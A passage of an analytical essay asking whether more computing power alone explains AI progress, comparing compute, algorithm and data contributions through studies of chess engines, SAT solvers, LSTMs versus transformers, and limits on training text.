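If compute grows fivefold a year, the delay formula given earlier implies that replacing the 22,000-fold software gain from 2014 to 2023 would take about six years. It would take less than one year if Whitfill's factor of nine were correct, and about ten if software efficiency had grown sixfold a year throughout the period. None of the studies in the table tested whether the methods of 2014 would have kept improving for that long.

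As the 30-point example shows, attributing a large share of progress to compute doesn't justify the stronger claim that compute alone was responsible. Yet MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a notice about the work of Mertens and his colleagues, reports that 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier is "explained by scale alone".

However, Mertens and colleagues calculated that more compute could have been enough to produce the whole gain at the frontier if everything else had stayed as it was for Llama 2 70B. By their formula, a version of that model with 5,000 times the compute would have scored about 89%, higher than GPT-4.5. This is some of the best evidence for the compute account because it changes only the amount of compute.

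But nobody has trained such a model, and by Hoffmann's rule it would need about 70 times as many tokens as Llama 2 70B. The formula also assumes that a tenfold increase in compute helps the methods of 2023 as much as those of 2025. When the researchers tested this assumption, compute seemed to help later models slightly more, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a finding. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the gains from better methods over a longer period depend on scale.

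The calculation uses 2023 as its base year. Even if it is right, it suggests only that the methods of 2023 might have been enough to reach the exam scores of 2025, but it can't show whether the methods of 2012 would have been enough to achieve anything similar.

### Compute spent on experiments

A defender of the compute account can object that all these studies undercount compute. They count only the operations in a model's training run, but developers also need compute for the experiments they run to find better methods. If more powerful computers led to those methods, some of the credit for software progress belongs to compute.

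There is good evidence that such experiments matter. Hoffmann and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to correct the balance between model size and data. Ho and colleagues calculated that the new balance cuts the compute needed at the frontier to between a quarter and a half of what the old balance required. According to Epoch AI's essay, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer who can't run large experiments would have trouble telling these from the ones that also work at large scale.

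The essay gives two more examples from post-training: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to reason before it answers. Either would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers could have had these ideas earlier, and sometimes did, but they needed larger models to find out that the ideas worked.

The available machines also affect which methods succeed. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that newer designs may succeed partly because they use large multiplications that modern chips can carry out in parallel. An older design can be the better choice when compute is scarce, so researchers with slower machines might have had no reason to switch.

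However, good methods also lead companies to buy more compute. Whitfill's criticism starts from the fact that developers look at how well a method does in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on it. A method that keeps improving with scale gives them a reason to buy more chips. So if compute deserves indirect credit for the methods that experiments uncovered, good methods also deserve some for companies' spending on compute.

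Experiments also need ideas to test, and some important ideas can be tested without a large experiment. The first transformer's training run was small even for 2017, though its developers must also have used compute on earlier versions.

If compute for experiments drives software progress, one might expect that progress to speed up as compute becomes more plentiful. Ho and colleagues looked for such a change between 2016 and 2020 and found no strong evidence of a drastic one. This counts only slightly against the view that growth in compute alone explains AI progress, because the data were too noisy to reveal a small change. Later improvements may also be harder to find, so developers might need ever more experiments just to keep the same pace.

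Nobody has measured how much of software progress depended on having more compute for experiments. According to Epoch AI's essay, some models of AI research include only research effort as a cause of software progress, while others also include experimental compute. If half of the software progress in the Rosetta Stone estimate came from additional compute for experiments, compute's total share would rise from 46% to 73%.

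The objection therefore gives good reason to think that growing compute was necessary, and fair reason to think that it was the largest contributor if its indirect effects are counted. But it doesn't support the claim that compute was sufficient while methods stayed the same, because it explains how compute could have changed those methods. Anyone using the objection to defend the compute-only explanation has to argue instead that more compute would have led researchers to the transformer and its successors at about the same time whatever else happened, and none of these studies tested that.

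## What old methods would do with today's computers

Statistical studies can only estimate how one year's methods would have performed on another year's computers, but in a few fields researchers have run the experiment. Running an old program on a new machine tests the third premise directly, because only the compute changes. Running a new program on an old machine instead shows whether the old machine was too weak for the job or people lacked a good enough program.

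### Chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chips made for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (LessWrong, 2021), Hippke examined whether a home computer of that time could have done the same with a better program. He had Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, play against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, measured how much weaker the copy was, and then kept halving the time.

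He gives the results as Elo ratings. A player rated 400 above the opponent scores about ten times as many points. Kasparov's rating was about 2,860.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Stockfish would therefore reach Kasparov's level at around 86,000 positions per move, about 200 times fewer than in the first row. The returns to compute also diminish steeply. Going from 4,300 positions to 68,000 adds about 900 points, but going from one million to 17 million adds only about 100.

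In 2020, Hippke first estimated from general measures of processor speed that a 486 processor available in 1994 would be fast enough. When he used Stockfish's own speed on old processors instead, the date moved to 1997, which he considers closer to reality. The programs that people actually ran on PCs did not reach that level until around 2006. The exact year remains doubtful because his matching of speeds to dates could be off by a factor of a few for old machines. In one benchmark he lists, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examines 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds he allows per move, which would already have been enough.

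An ordinary PC in the mid-1990s was probably fast enough for world-class chess but lacked the program. Nobody could easily have written Stockfish 8 then, though. Its developers test their changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the machines of 1997, so the program is partly a product of later computing power. Deep Blue won with the methods of its day because IBM made up for a weaker program with much more hardware. It reached that level about nine years before PC programs did.

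To test the third premise, Hippke had to reverse the experiment. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he ran Rebel 6, a strong PC program of the 1990s, on a modern computer against a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This result doesn't show how much the new hardware helped, because even on a 1990s PC, Rebel would be expected to draw about one game in 2,200, based on its published rating.

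Hippke compared two versions of the chess program Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, but good PC processors had become only about eight times as fast. Faster hardware alone would have closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list. At that pace of hardware improvement, the 2013 version would have needed about 13 years to make the progress Stockfish made in eight. Hippke tested only very fast games, and the two versions share most of their design. Still, the third premise looks sound in chess, where an old program that searches through positions keeps improving with more compute and reaches the same strength a few years later.

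### Logic solvers

Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether any combination of true and false values for a set of variables meets every condition on a list. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so a solver that tried them all could handle only about ten more variables in the same time on a computer 1,000 times as fast.

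Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared 20 years of progress in solvers with 20 years of progress in hardware. They ran each solver on the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes per problem, on a 1999 PC and on a 2019 server.

| Solver | Problems solved, 1999 machine | Problems solved, 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
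| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, and old solvers on the new machine solved 80. Fichte and colleagues call this a slight advantage for the algorithms, with no clear winner. Old solvers on the old machine solved 53 on average, and new solvers on the new machine solved 191. New hardware alone therefore added 27 problems and new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, so about half of the gain required both.

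The old solvers also gained very different amounts from the new machine. Siege solved two and a half times as many problems on it, while Grasp solved only three more, despite twenty years of progress in hardware. Another twenty years of such progress would not have brought Grasp near the solvers of 2019 unless its gains had accelerated.

Solvers of a still older design, which choose values for variables one by one and go back when they hit a contradiction, did much worse. From the late 1990s, new solvers, including all six in the table, also worked out which choices had caused the contradiction and recorded that combination so they never tried it again. SATO, the best of the old solvers that Fichte and colleagues tested, solved 15 problems on the old machine and 19 on the new one. Satz went from 7 to 9. The table's comparison between old and new therefore starts after the most important change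 of method.

A small addition can sometimes make an old method much more effective. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a plain backtracking solver that solved 4 problems on the 2019 machine. It solved 45 when a second program simplified each problem first. On the 1999 machine, the simplifying program did not help.

Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems or solvers might give different results. They also limited memory to 512 megabytes, which is normal for an old PC but very little for a 2019 server. Neither the choice of problems nor the memory limit does much to explain why Grasp barely improved while siege improved so much, since both solvers ran on the same problems under the same limits.

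### A digit reader from 1989

The chess programs and SAT solvers tested here don't learn from examples, so they are only a rough guide to machine learning. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images in three days on a workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on his laptop in 90 seconds. The original images are probably lost, so he made a substitute set from a later collection of digits.

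The faster computer produced the same kind of network in less time. Karpathy also trained the network for longer with the original method and data, found no substantial improvement, and then changed the method and the data.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 method, 1989 amount of data | 82 |
| 1989 method, about 7 times the data | 54 |
| Later methods, 1989 amount of data | 32 |
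| Later methods, about 7 times the data | 24 |

The later methods included a better measure of error, a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters, slightly shifted copies of the images as new examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't simply memorise the examples. The final version trained for almost four times as long as the original, so it would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. That was feasible at the time, so LeCun's team could have cut their errors by more than half on the machine they had if they had known these methods.

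None of this shows how a much larger network of the 1989 kind would have performed. Karpathy thought any big further gain would need one, and that he too would have got stuck in 1989 without a bigger computer. He also tried a small vision transformer, a newer design for images, and it did worse than the old design at that size. He noted that some later inventions only become useful in much larger networks.

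AlexNet comes close to testing an old method with far more compute. Like LeCun's 1989 network, it is a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. By the usual rule of six operations per connection and example, the 1989 training run took about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and AlexNet used about seven million times as much. The basic design clearly could use that much compute. But AlexNet also used dropout, a different non-linear function and a far larger collection of labelled images, so it was not simply the 1989 method with more compute.

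### LSTMs and transformers

For language, the important comparison is between the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design before 2017. An LSTM is a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of what it has read in a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate for each design in the same way and measured how the loss fell as compute increased. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The transformer's advantage therefore depends on scale, and it grows as the required performance rises.

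They fitted a power law to each design, assuming that no model can get below a loss of 1.9 on this text:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × compute^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × compute^(−0.093)

They define the compute-equivalent gain as a function instead of a single number. If an LSTM trained with compute *C* does as well as a transformer trained with *C*/*f*(*C*), then *f*(*C*) is the gain at that point. To find what an LSTM needs to match a particular transformer, one sets the two losses equal and solves for the LSTM's compute:

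LSTM compute ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × (transformer compute)^1.39

Because the exponent is 1.39, the LSTM's compute has to grow faster than the transformer's for the two to keep performing equally well. However fast compute grows, a year of progress with transformers would take about 1.4 years with LSTMs. The table applies the formula to four amounts of compute, and its last column gives the delay if compute grows fivefold a year.

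| Modern transformer trained with | LSTM needs | Multiple | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 | 1.7 years |
| 7.4 × 10¹⁸ (the first transformer's compute) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 200 | 3.3 years |
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3's compute) | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 12,000 | 5.9 years |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4's compute) | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 63,000 | 6.9 years |

An LSTM would need about eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run, to match a modern transformer trained with GPT-3's compute. Even so, the delay is under seven years in every row of the table. If the LSTM follows this curve, a weaker version of the compute explanation still holds, in which the same abilities arrive some years later.

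Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, they estimate that all the improvements since the LSTM together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and correcting the early advice on how to balance model size and data accounts for a factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The other improvements they counted contribute a combined factor of 2.6.

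In small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together might be worth only about 20-fold. If so, only developers who could afford enormous training runs got the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the decade up to 2023. Developers training at the small scale might have gained less from ten years of new methods than from ten years of faster chips, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate gave a 32-fold improvement.

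Scale-dependence also means that the measured rate of software progress depends on which older method is the baseline. If researchers had invented nothing after the transformer with mixture-of-experts, a technique that sends each token through only part of the network, their models would still seem to gain about 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs, because developers kept making them bigger. But the models would remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size, so progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

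### How far the result stretches

The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The extrapolation to 2023 extends to about 100,000 times more compute than the data covers, and the last two rows of the table go further. At a loss of 4.4, the lowest at which the paper compares the two designs, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 1.2%. Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, described this kind of extrapolation as heroic and pointed out that scale-dependence might itself change with scale.

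A small error in the slopes makes a big difference over such a wide range of computing power. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, with the fitted curve held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The corresponding delay would range only from about four years to six and a half. Rounding in the two formulas' constants could by itself change the larger multiples in the table by a factor of two.

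The comparison may be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. As a precedent for such a gap closing, they mention that transformers trained with SGD, an older procedure for adjusting parameters, long seemed inherently worse than those trained with its successor, Adam, until a later study found settings that nearly removed the difference. Gundlach and colleagues also used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012, not a later version such as xLSTM. That is the right choice for testing what old methods would do, but the result doesn't show that all LSTM designs are inferior to transformers.

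Other studies of scaling disagree about how much design matters. Gundlach and colleagues cite two, from 2017 and 2022, that found little change in the exponent between designs. A third, from 2021, compared LSTMs and transformers on speech and found a steeper curve for transformers. If the first two are right about language as well, the LSTM would stay behind the transformer by a fixed factor, and a 29-fold gap would mean a delay of only about two years.

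But the experiment may also overstate how well the LSTM performs, because the passages were only 128 tokens long, or a few sentences. An LSTM has to fit everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, and a test on short passages doesn't measure how much it loses over a long document. To help someone plan a complicated attack or write a large program, a model has to keep track of much more text than that.

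The other reason is that an LSTM is slow, because it has to finish one token before starting the next. Each step begins from the memory left by the previous step, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row. A transformer with 100 layers needs only about 100 steps for the same passage during training, because the whole text is already there and each layer can work on all the tokens at once. Modern AI chips are fast because they do thousands of calculations in parallel, so an LSTM's long chain of small steps leaves much of the chip idle.

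Developers can partly get round this by feeding the LSTM many passages at the same time. This helps only up to a point, because the network adjusts its parameters only after processing the whole batch, and beyond some size a larger batch adds little to what it learns. The corrections also have to travel back through the same chain of steps, so developers usually cut the chain short. Gundlach and colleagues cut it after 32 tokens. Two models can therefore use the same number of operations but take very different times to train. The formula counts only operations, so training an LSTM with 10²⁷ FLOP would take longer than the table suggests, and probably cost much more.

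### Would someone have found the transformer anyway?

A defender of the compute account might accept all this and argue that compute makes better methods easy to find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a good reason to think so. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that researchers would be unlikely to miss it. A careful version might be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a clumsy one 100 times. On a small computer, the clumsy version might look no better than a well-tuned LSTM.

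Forethought also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues, who credit mixture-of-experts with a fixed twofold gain, underestimate how much the gains from new methods depend on scale. One other study estimates the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7-fold with 10²² FLOP, and another estimates it at 20-fold with 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are inconsistent, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute.

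This argument is a reason to think that growth in compute would eventually have led to the transformer or something like it. The date would still be uncertain, because somebody had to think of the idea, and companies might have bought less compute while they had only LSTMs to run on it.

### Old transformers

The case for computing power alone is much easier to make starting from the methods of 2017 instead of 2012. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer by replacing four later components with older ones close to those of the original design. Its curve is almost as steep as the modern one, with an exponent of 0.089 instead of 0.093. If both curves hold at GPT-4's scale, the retro version would need only about three times as much compute, which is less than a year of growth.

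This casts doubt on the idea that a long series of refinements made transformers powerful. Judging by tests of each change alone, the four together should have produced a 3.55-fold gain, but they produced only a 1.33-fold gain in the small models. Gundlach and colleagues note, however, that some refinements that save little compute make training more stable, and others let developers spread one run over many chips. An unmodified transformer from 2017 might have followed the same curve in principle and still failed partway through a run of GPT-4's size.

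But a method includes more than the network's design. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are both transformers and were trained with about the same amount of compute, five years apart. GPT-3 did better than chance on the MMLU exam, which smaller models in its family did not. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores of 80.4% to 85.3% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on how long it reasons before answering. Epoch AI calculates from this pair that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

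If the components of the network account for only a factor of about three, most of the difference must have other causes. The newer model uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token, against GPT-3's 175 billion, so the same compute covers far more text. If pre-training used all of that compute, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 14 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-3 learned from. OpenAI also chose text with a focus on science and code, and then trained the model to reason. Epoch AI suspects that better data explain most software progress in general.

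The comparison is imperfect because the training figure leaves out the compute that gpt-oss-20b uses to reason before it answers. If larger models wrote some of its training text, the figure also leaves out their compute.

The gpt-oss models also give the compute account some support. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold in both. That model took almost ten times as many chip-hours to train as gpt-oss-20b. By OpenAI's judgement, the methods of 2025 did not produce a seriously dangerous model even with several times GPT-3's compute. Better software alone would therefore not have made a computer of 2020 dangerous, whereas in chess, better software was all that a PC of 1997 lacked.

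### Which methods could have become dangerous

The third premise is most plausible for the transformer with pre-training on large amounts of text, the method developers had by about 2020. More compute would have kept lowering its loss, and the components added later save too little compute to change the date by much. It is unclear whether a lower loss would have given such a model dangerous abilities without better data or training in reasoning.

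In theory, the premise might hold for the LSTM. The fitted curve puts it about six or seven years behind at the scale of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and slow training would add to that delay. This is strong evidence that computing power alone doesn't explain the date, since anyone who counts from 2012 has to explain why the risk didn't come most of a decade later.

The premise fails for methods that had already levelled off. With twenty years of faster hardware, Grasp solved only three more problems out of 200 and the backtracking solvers gained almost nothing. Longer training did little for the 1989 digit reader at its original size. A method's age alone doesn't show whether it has levelled off. Siege is only seven years younger than Grasp, and a chess program's search improves with almost any amount of extra compute, though each increase helps less. A defender of the compute account would therefore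 have to show, method by method, that the earlier AI systems would have kept improving with more compute.

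## What compute can do without more or better data

A method that keeps improving with more compute also needs data to learn from. Most of the estimates so far assume that data grew along with compute, because developers increased both. If the data had not changed, a language model would have stopped improving at a level that researchers can roughly calculate.

### The lowest loss a fixed text allows

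Developers who have only one collection of text, and who use it once, can spend more compute only by making the model larger. In Hoffmann's formula, the loss from limited size then shrinks towards zero. What remains is the loss of a perfect predictor plus the loss from limited text:

lowest loss = *E* + *B*/*D*^β

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the predicted loss of a model trained on one billion tokens stays above 1.69 + 410.7 ÷ (10⁹)^0.28, or about 2.93, however large the model is. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the limit is about 1.85. The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues change these limits only slightly, to 2.88 and 1.89.

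The last column of the table shows how much training compute a model of the best size would need to reach each corrected loss if it had plenty of text.

| Collection | Tokens | Lowest loss (published constants) | Lowest loss (corrected) | Compute for the same loss with plenty of text (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus (1994) | about 130 million | 3.89 | 4.06 | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| One Billion Word Benchmark (2013) | about 1 billion | 2.93 | 2.88 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
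| OpenWebText (2019) | about 9 billion | 2.36 | 2.29 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3's training text (2020) | 300 billion | 1.94 | 1.95 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chinchilla's training text (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 1.85 | 1.89 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

By this arithmetic, an infinitely large transformer trained for one pass over the 2013 collection would do no better than a model with about 300 million parameters trained on seven billion tokens. Training that smaller model would take less than twice the compute used for the original transformer and about 1/24,000 of the compute used for GPT-3. Even unlimited computing power in 2013 would therefore not have produced anything like GPT-3 from that collection.

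The figures for small collections are rough, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 15 for a collection of one million tokens, which is worse than random guessing, so it clearly fails somewhere below 5 billion tokens.

A defender of the compute account could also object that more text existed in 2013 than researchers usually worked with. By 2007, Google's engineers had trained a language model for translation on up to two trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla used 15 years later. Their model mostly counted how often short strings of words occurred, and this method could not learn much from so much text. So a lack of data held back most researchers, but a company like Google lacked a better method and the compute to run it.

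### Reading the same text again

The formula assumes that a model is trained on each piece of text once. Even Chinchilla was trained on its web pages 1.24 times on average and on Wikipedia 3.4 times. A developer with spare compute could train a model on all of its data many times.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much extra compute can improve a model when data is limited. They used 200 million tokens of web text and put no limit on compute. They first used developers' usual methods, repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both lowered the loss on unseen text for a while, then raised it because the models were memorising the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

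Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and makes memorising harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that setting, larger models kept getting better. The researchers also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, since each model picks up somewhat different patterns.

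| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Equivalent amount of text under the usual recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe, well tuned | 3.75 | 1 time |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| The same, with unlimited models averaged | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The gains from the best models the researchers actually trained were equivalent to having 2.09 and 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest the advantage would be about the same for larger datasets, though they expect those curves to be noisy.

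If so, unlimited compute has about the same effect as five times as much text. A developer who increases compute fivefold a year needs about 2.2 times as many tokens each year to keep model size and data in balance, so five times as much text would be enough for about two years of growth. It would not have closed the gap between the billion tokens of 2013 and the 300 billion used to train GPT-3.

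The first row is the strongest evidence against the claim that compute alone is enough. With the usual recipe, extra compute stopped helping and then made results worse, and it became useful again only after a change of method. But the changes were weight decay and averaging, which are both decades old, so researchers with huge computers and little text would probably have tried them.

Kim and colleagues report a much larger gain from a second experiment, in which they trained an existing Llama model further on mathematical text. Eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. This comparison is less fair than the first because the single model used another team's settings, and better settings and repeating the data account for about half of the ten points that Kim and colleagues gained with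 the smaller set.

### How long breakthroughs waited for data

In image recognition, data were scarce before 2009. Most collections of labelled pictures held tens of thousands of images. That year Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented ImageNet, with 3.2 million photographs that they had found through web searches and paid people online to check. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, and even that was barely enough for its 60 million parameters. Its developers wrote that without shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, the network would have memorised its examples, forcing them to use a much smaller one.

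Computation was a small part of the work of making ImageNet, which needed people to put photographs online and other people to label them. The web and digital cameras depend on cheap chips, so progress in hardware also contributed to the photographs. But counting that contribution widens "computing power" from the compute used to train AI to the whole digital economy.

Text from the web needs little human labelling, because a model learns by predicting the next word and the text already contains it. The amount of text used for training grew from about nine billion tokens for OpenWebText to 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla in three years. Compute and data grew together over this period. *Data-Driven Breakthroughs and Future Directions in AI Infrastructure* (2025), a review, attributes most of the breakthroughs of the past fifteen years to compute and data, and gives design changes a smaller role.

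Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, suggested in a 2016 essay for the website Edge that a lack of good training datasets was why AI had taken half a century to reach goals that two of its founders expected to reach in a summer. In the essay, which beSpacific reprints in part, he compared the dates of well-known breakthroughs with the dates of the algorithm and the dataset behind each. According to Quanto's (2016) summary, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the breakthroughs came about 18 years after the algorithm but less than three years after the dataset.

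The comparison covers only six breakthroughs, and he chose them knowing how they had turned out. One is Deep Blue, which he matched with a 1991 collection of grandmaster games, although its strength came mainly from search and special chips. Researchers also tend to build a dataset once they think a task is within reach, which shortens the time between dataset and breakthrough even if the data didn't cause the breakthrough.

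Even if both averages are right, they don't show whether AI was held back by data or by compute. Computers became thousands of times faster during a typical 18-year wait, so we would also expect a long delay after the algorithm if compute was the limit. The figures do count against the idea that a lack of new algorithms held AI back.

### Old and new data side by side

An experiment from September 2026 compared the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of web text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The collections range from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, made up of pages that a trained program selected as likely to improve a model.

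The researchers then combined recipes and collections from different years in training runs of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They trained all 49 combinations at one of these compute levels. The models had learned from different text, so the researchers could not compare their losses and instead used ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
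|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15, from the yearly rate | 1.57 |

Better data therefore gave about three times the gain of better recipes. Multiplying the two gains would give a factor of 44, but changing both at once gave only about 15, so each improvement adds less when the other is already present. The researchers call the two mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. That calculation uses test scores, where gains can add up even if their equivalents in compute do not multiply. It also rests on a single run for each combination.

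The researchers acknowledge the limits of their experiments, the largest of which used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3. Small models can store little, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while a large model may cope with a lot of low-quality text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would then have to train on dozens of times. The researchers also think better training recipes mainly helped by keeping huge runs from failing, which a small run can't show.

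The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and program code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because most of that material doesn't help with everyday multiple-choice questions. A test of programming or chemistry might have reversed the order. The researchers also tuned only some training settings, mainly the learning rate, and they warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty in the gains from better recipes.

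The experiment may understate the importance of data. A balanced run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about six billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply, but a run the size of GPT-3 would need far more. By the corrected formula, training once on OpenWebText's nine billion tokens can match a balanced run of at most about 10²¹ FLOP. Beyond that point, OpenWebText would fall further behind with every increase in compute, however good its pages were.

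### Is "algorithmic" progress mostly data?

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Epoch AI's essay on software progress describes his argument as the best case for that view. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often artificial text, chosen to suit the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay a great deal for data. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

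Millidge's example is Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025. He considers its design and training methods practically the same as those of Llama 2, from 2023, yet it performs far better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to its training data. He had also proposed testing this by training old and new designs on both old and new datasets, and he expected the data to matter more than the design. The 2026 experiment supported his prediction at small scale.

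Ho, the essay's author, agrees that data matter a great deal but doubts that better data can account for all the estimated software progress. His best guess is that this progress is tenfold a year, which would amount to a factor of about a million between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3. Some studies try to exclude models trained on artificial text or on a larger model's answers, and they still find very fast progress. But models improved in the year before his essay with little growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily than designs whose benefits depend on scale do.

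The experiments on LSTMs and transformers seem to leave an even smaller role for data. In an earlier version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues traced a 6,930-fold gain to changes in models and training, about twice their later estimate. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for roughly the same period, which leaves a factor of only about three for everything else, including data. But these figures come from the loss on standard text, so they are compatible with data having a larger effect on test scores. A collection chosen to teach mathematics or programming may raise scores far more than it lowers that loss.

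Millidge compares recent models to a pupil whose parents have drilled them for one exam since birth. If he is right, some of the progress from better data is only progress in passing tests, and the models are less capable than their scores suggest. The effect on risk depends on the subject. Drilling a model on general knowledge questions adds little risk, but drilling it to find faults in software teaches it a skill that could be dangerous.

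### When public text runs out

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pre-training grows fourfold each year. At these rates, the supply of text must eventually fall short of what developers have the compute to train on.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the total stock of public text written by people. The 2024 revision projects that the largest training sets will match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than is optimal for the computing power used, as many now do.

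By Hoffmann's estimates, a balanced model with ten trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, about 20 times the rough figure for gpt-oss-20b. Training it would take 1.75 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 35 times the compute of Grok 4. If the compute used in the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year from July 2025, it would reach that level in late 2027.

But the largest known training run had not grown by September 2026. The forecast date depends on how fast compute grows, so if developers stay at that level, public text will last longer than the forecast implies. Villalobos and colleagues don't expect progress to end when the text runs out. They point to learning from other kinds of data, methods that get more out of each token, and text generated by models.

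### Turning compute into data

If computers can generate training data, then compute can supply the data too, and the limit described so far disappears. This is the best defense of the view that compute explains nearly everything, and part of it is certainly true.

In games, compute can fully replace human data. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo Lee, learned Go without any human games by playing against itself. The rules determined who had won, so each game gave it new and reliable examples, and more compute meant more data.

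Kim and colleagues found that a language model can learn from model-written text, even though language has no such referee. They had a model with 300 million parameters write new text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the mixture. The loss fell from 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size to about 3.43, as low as an infinitely large single model would get from the original text alone. When eight models wrote the text together, the new model reached 3.36.

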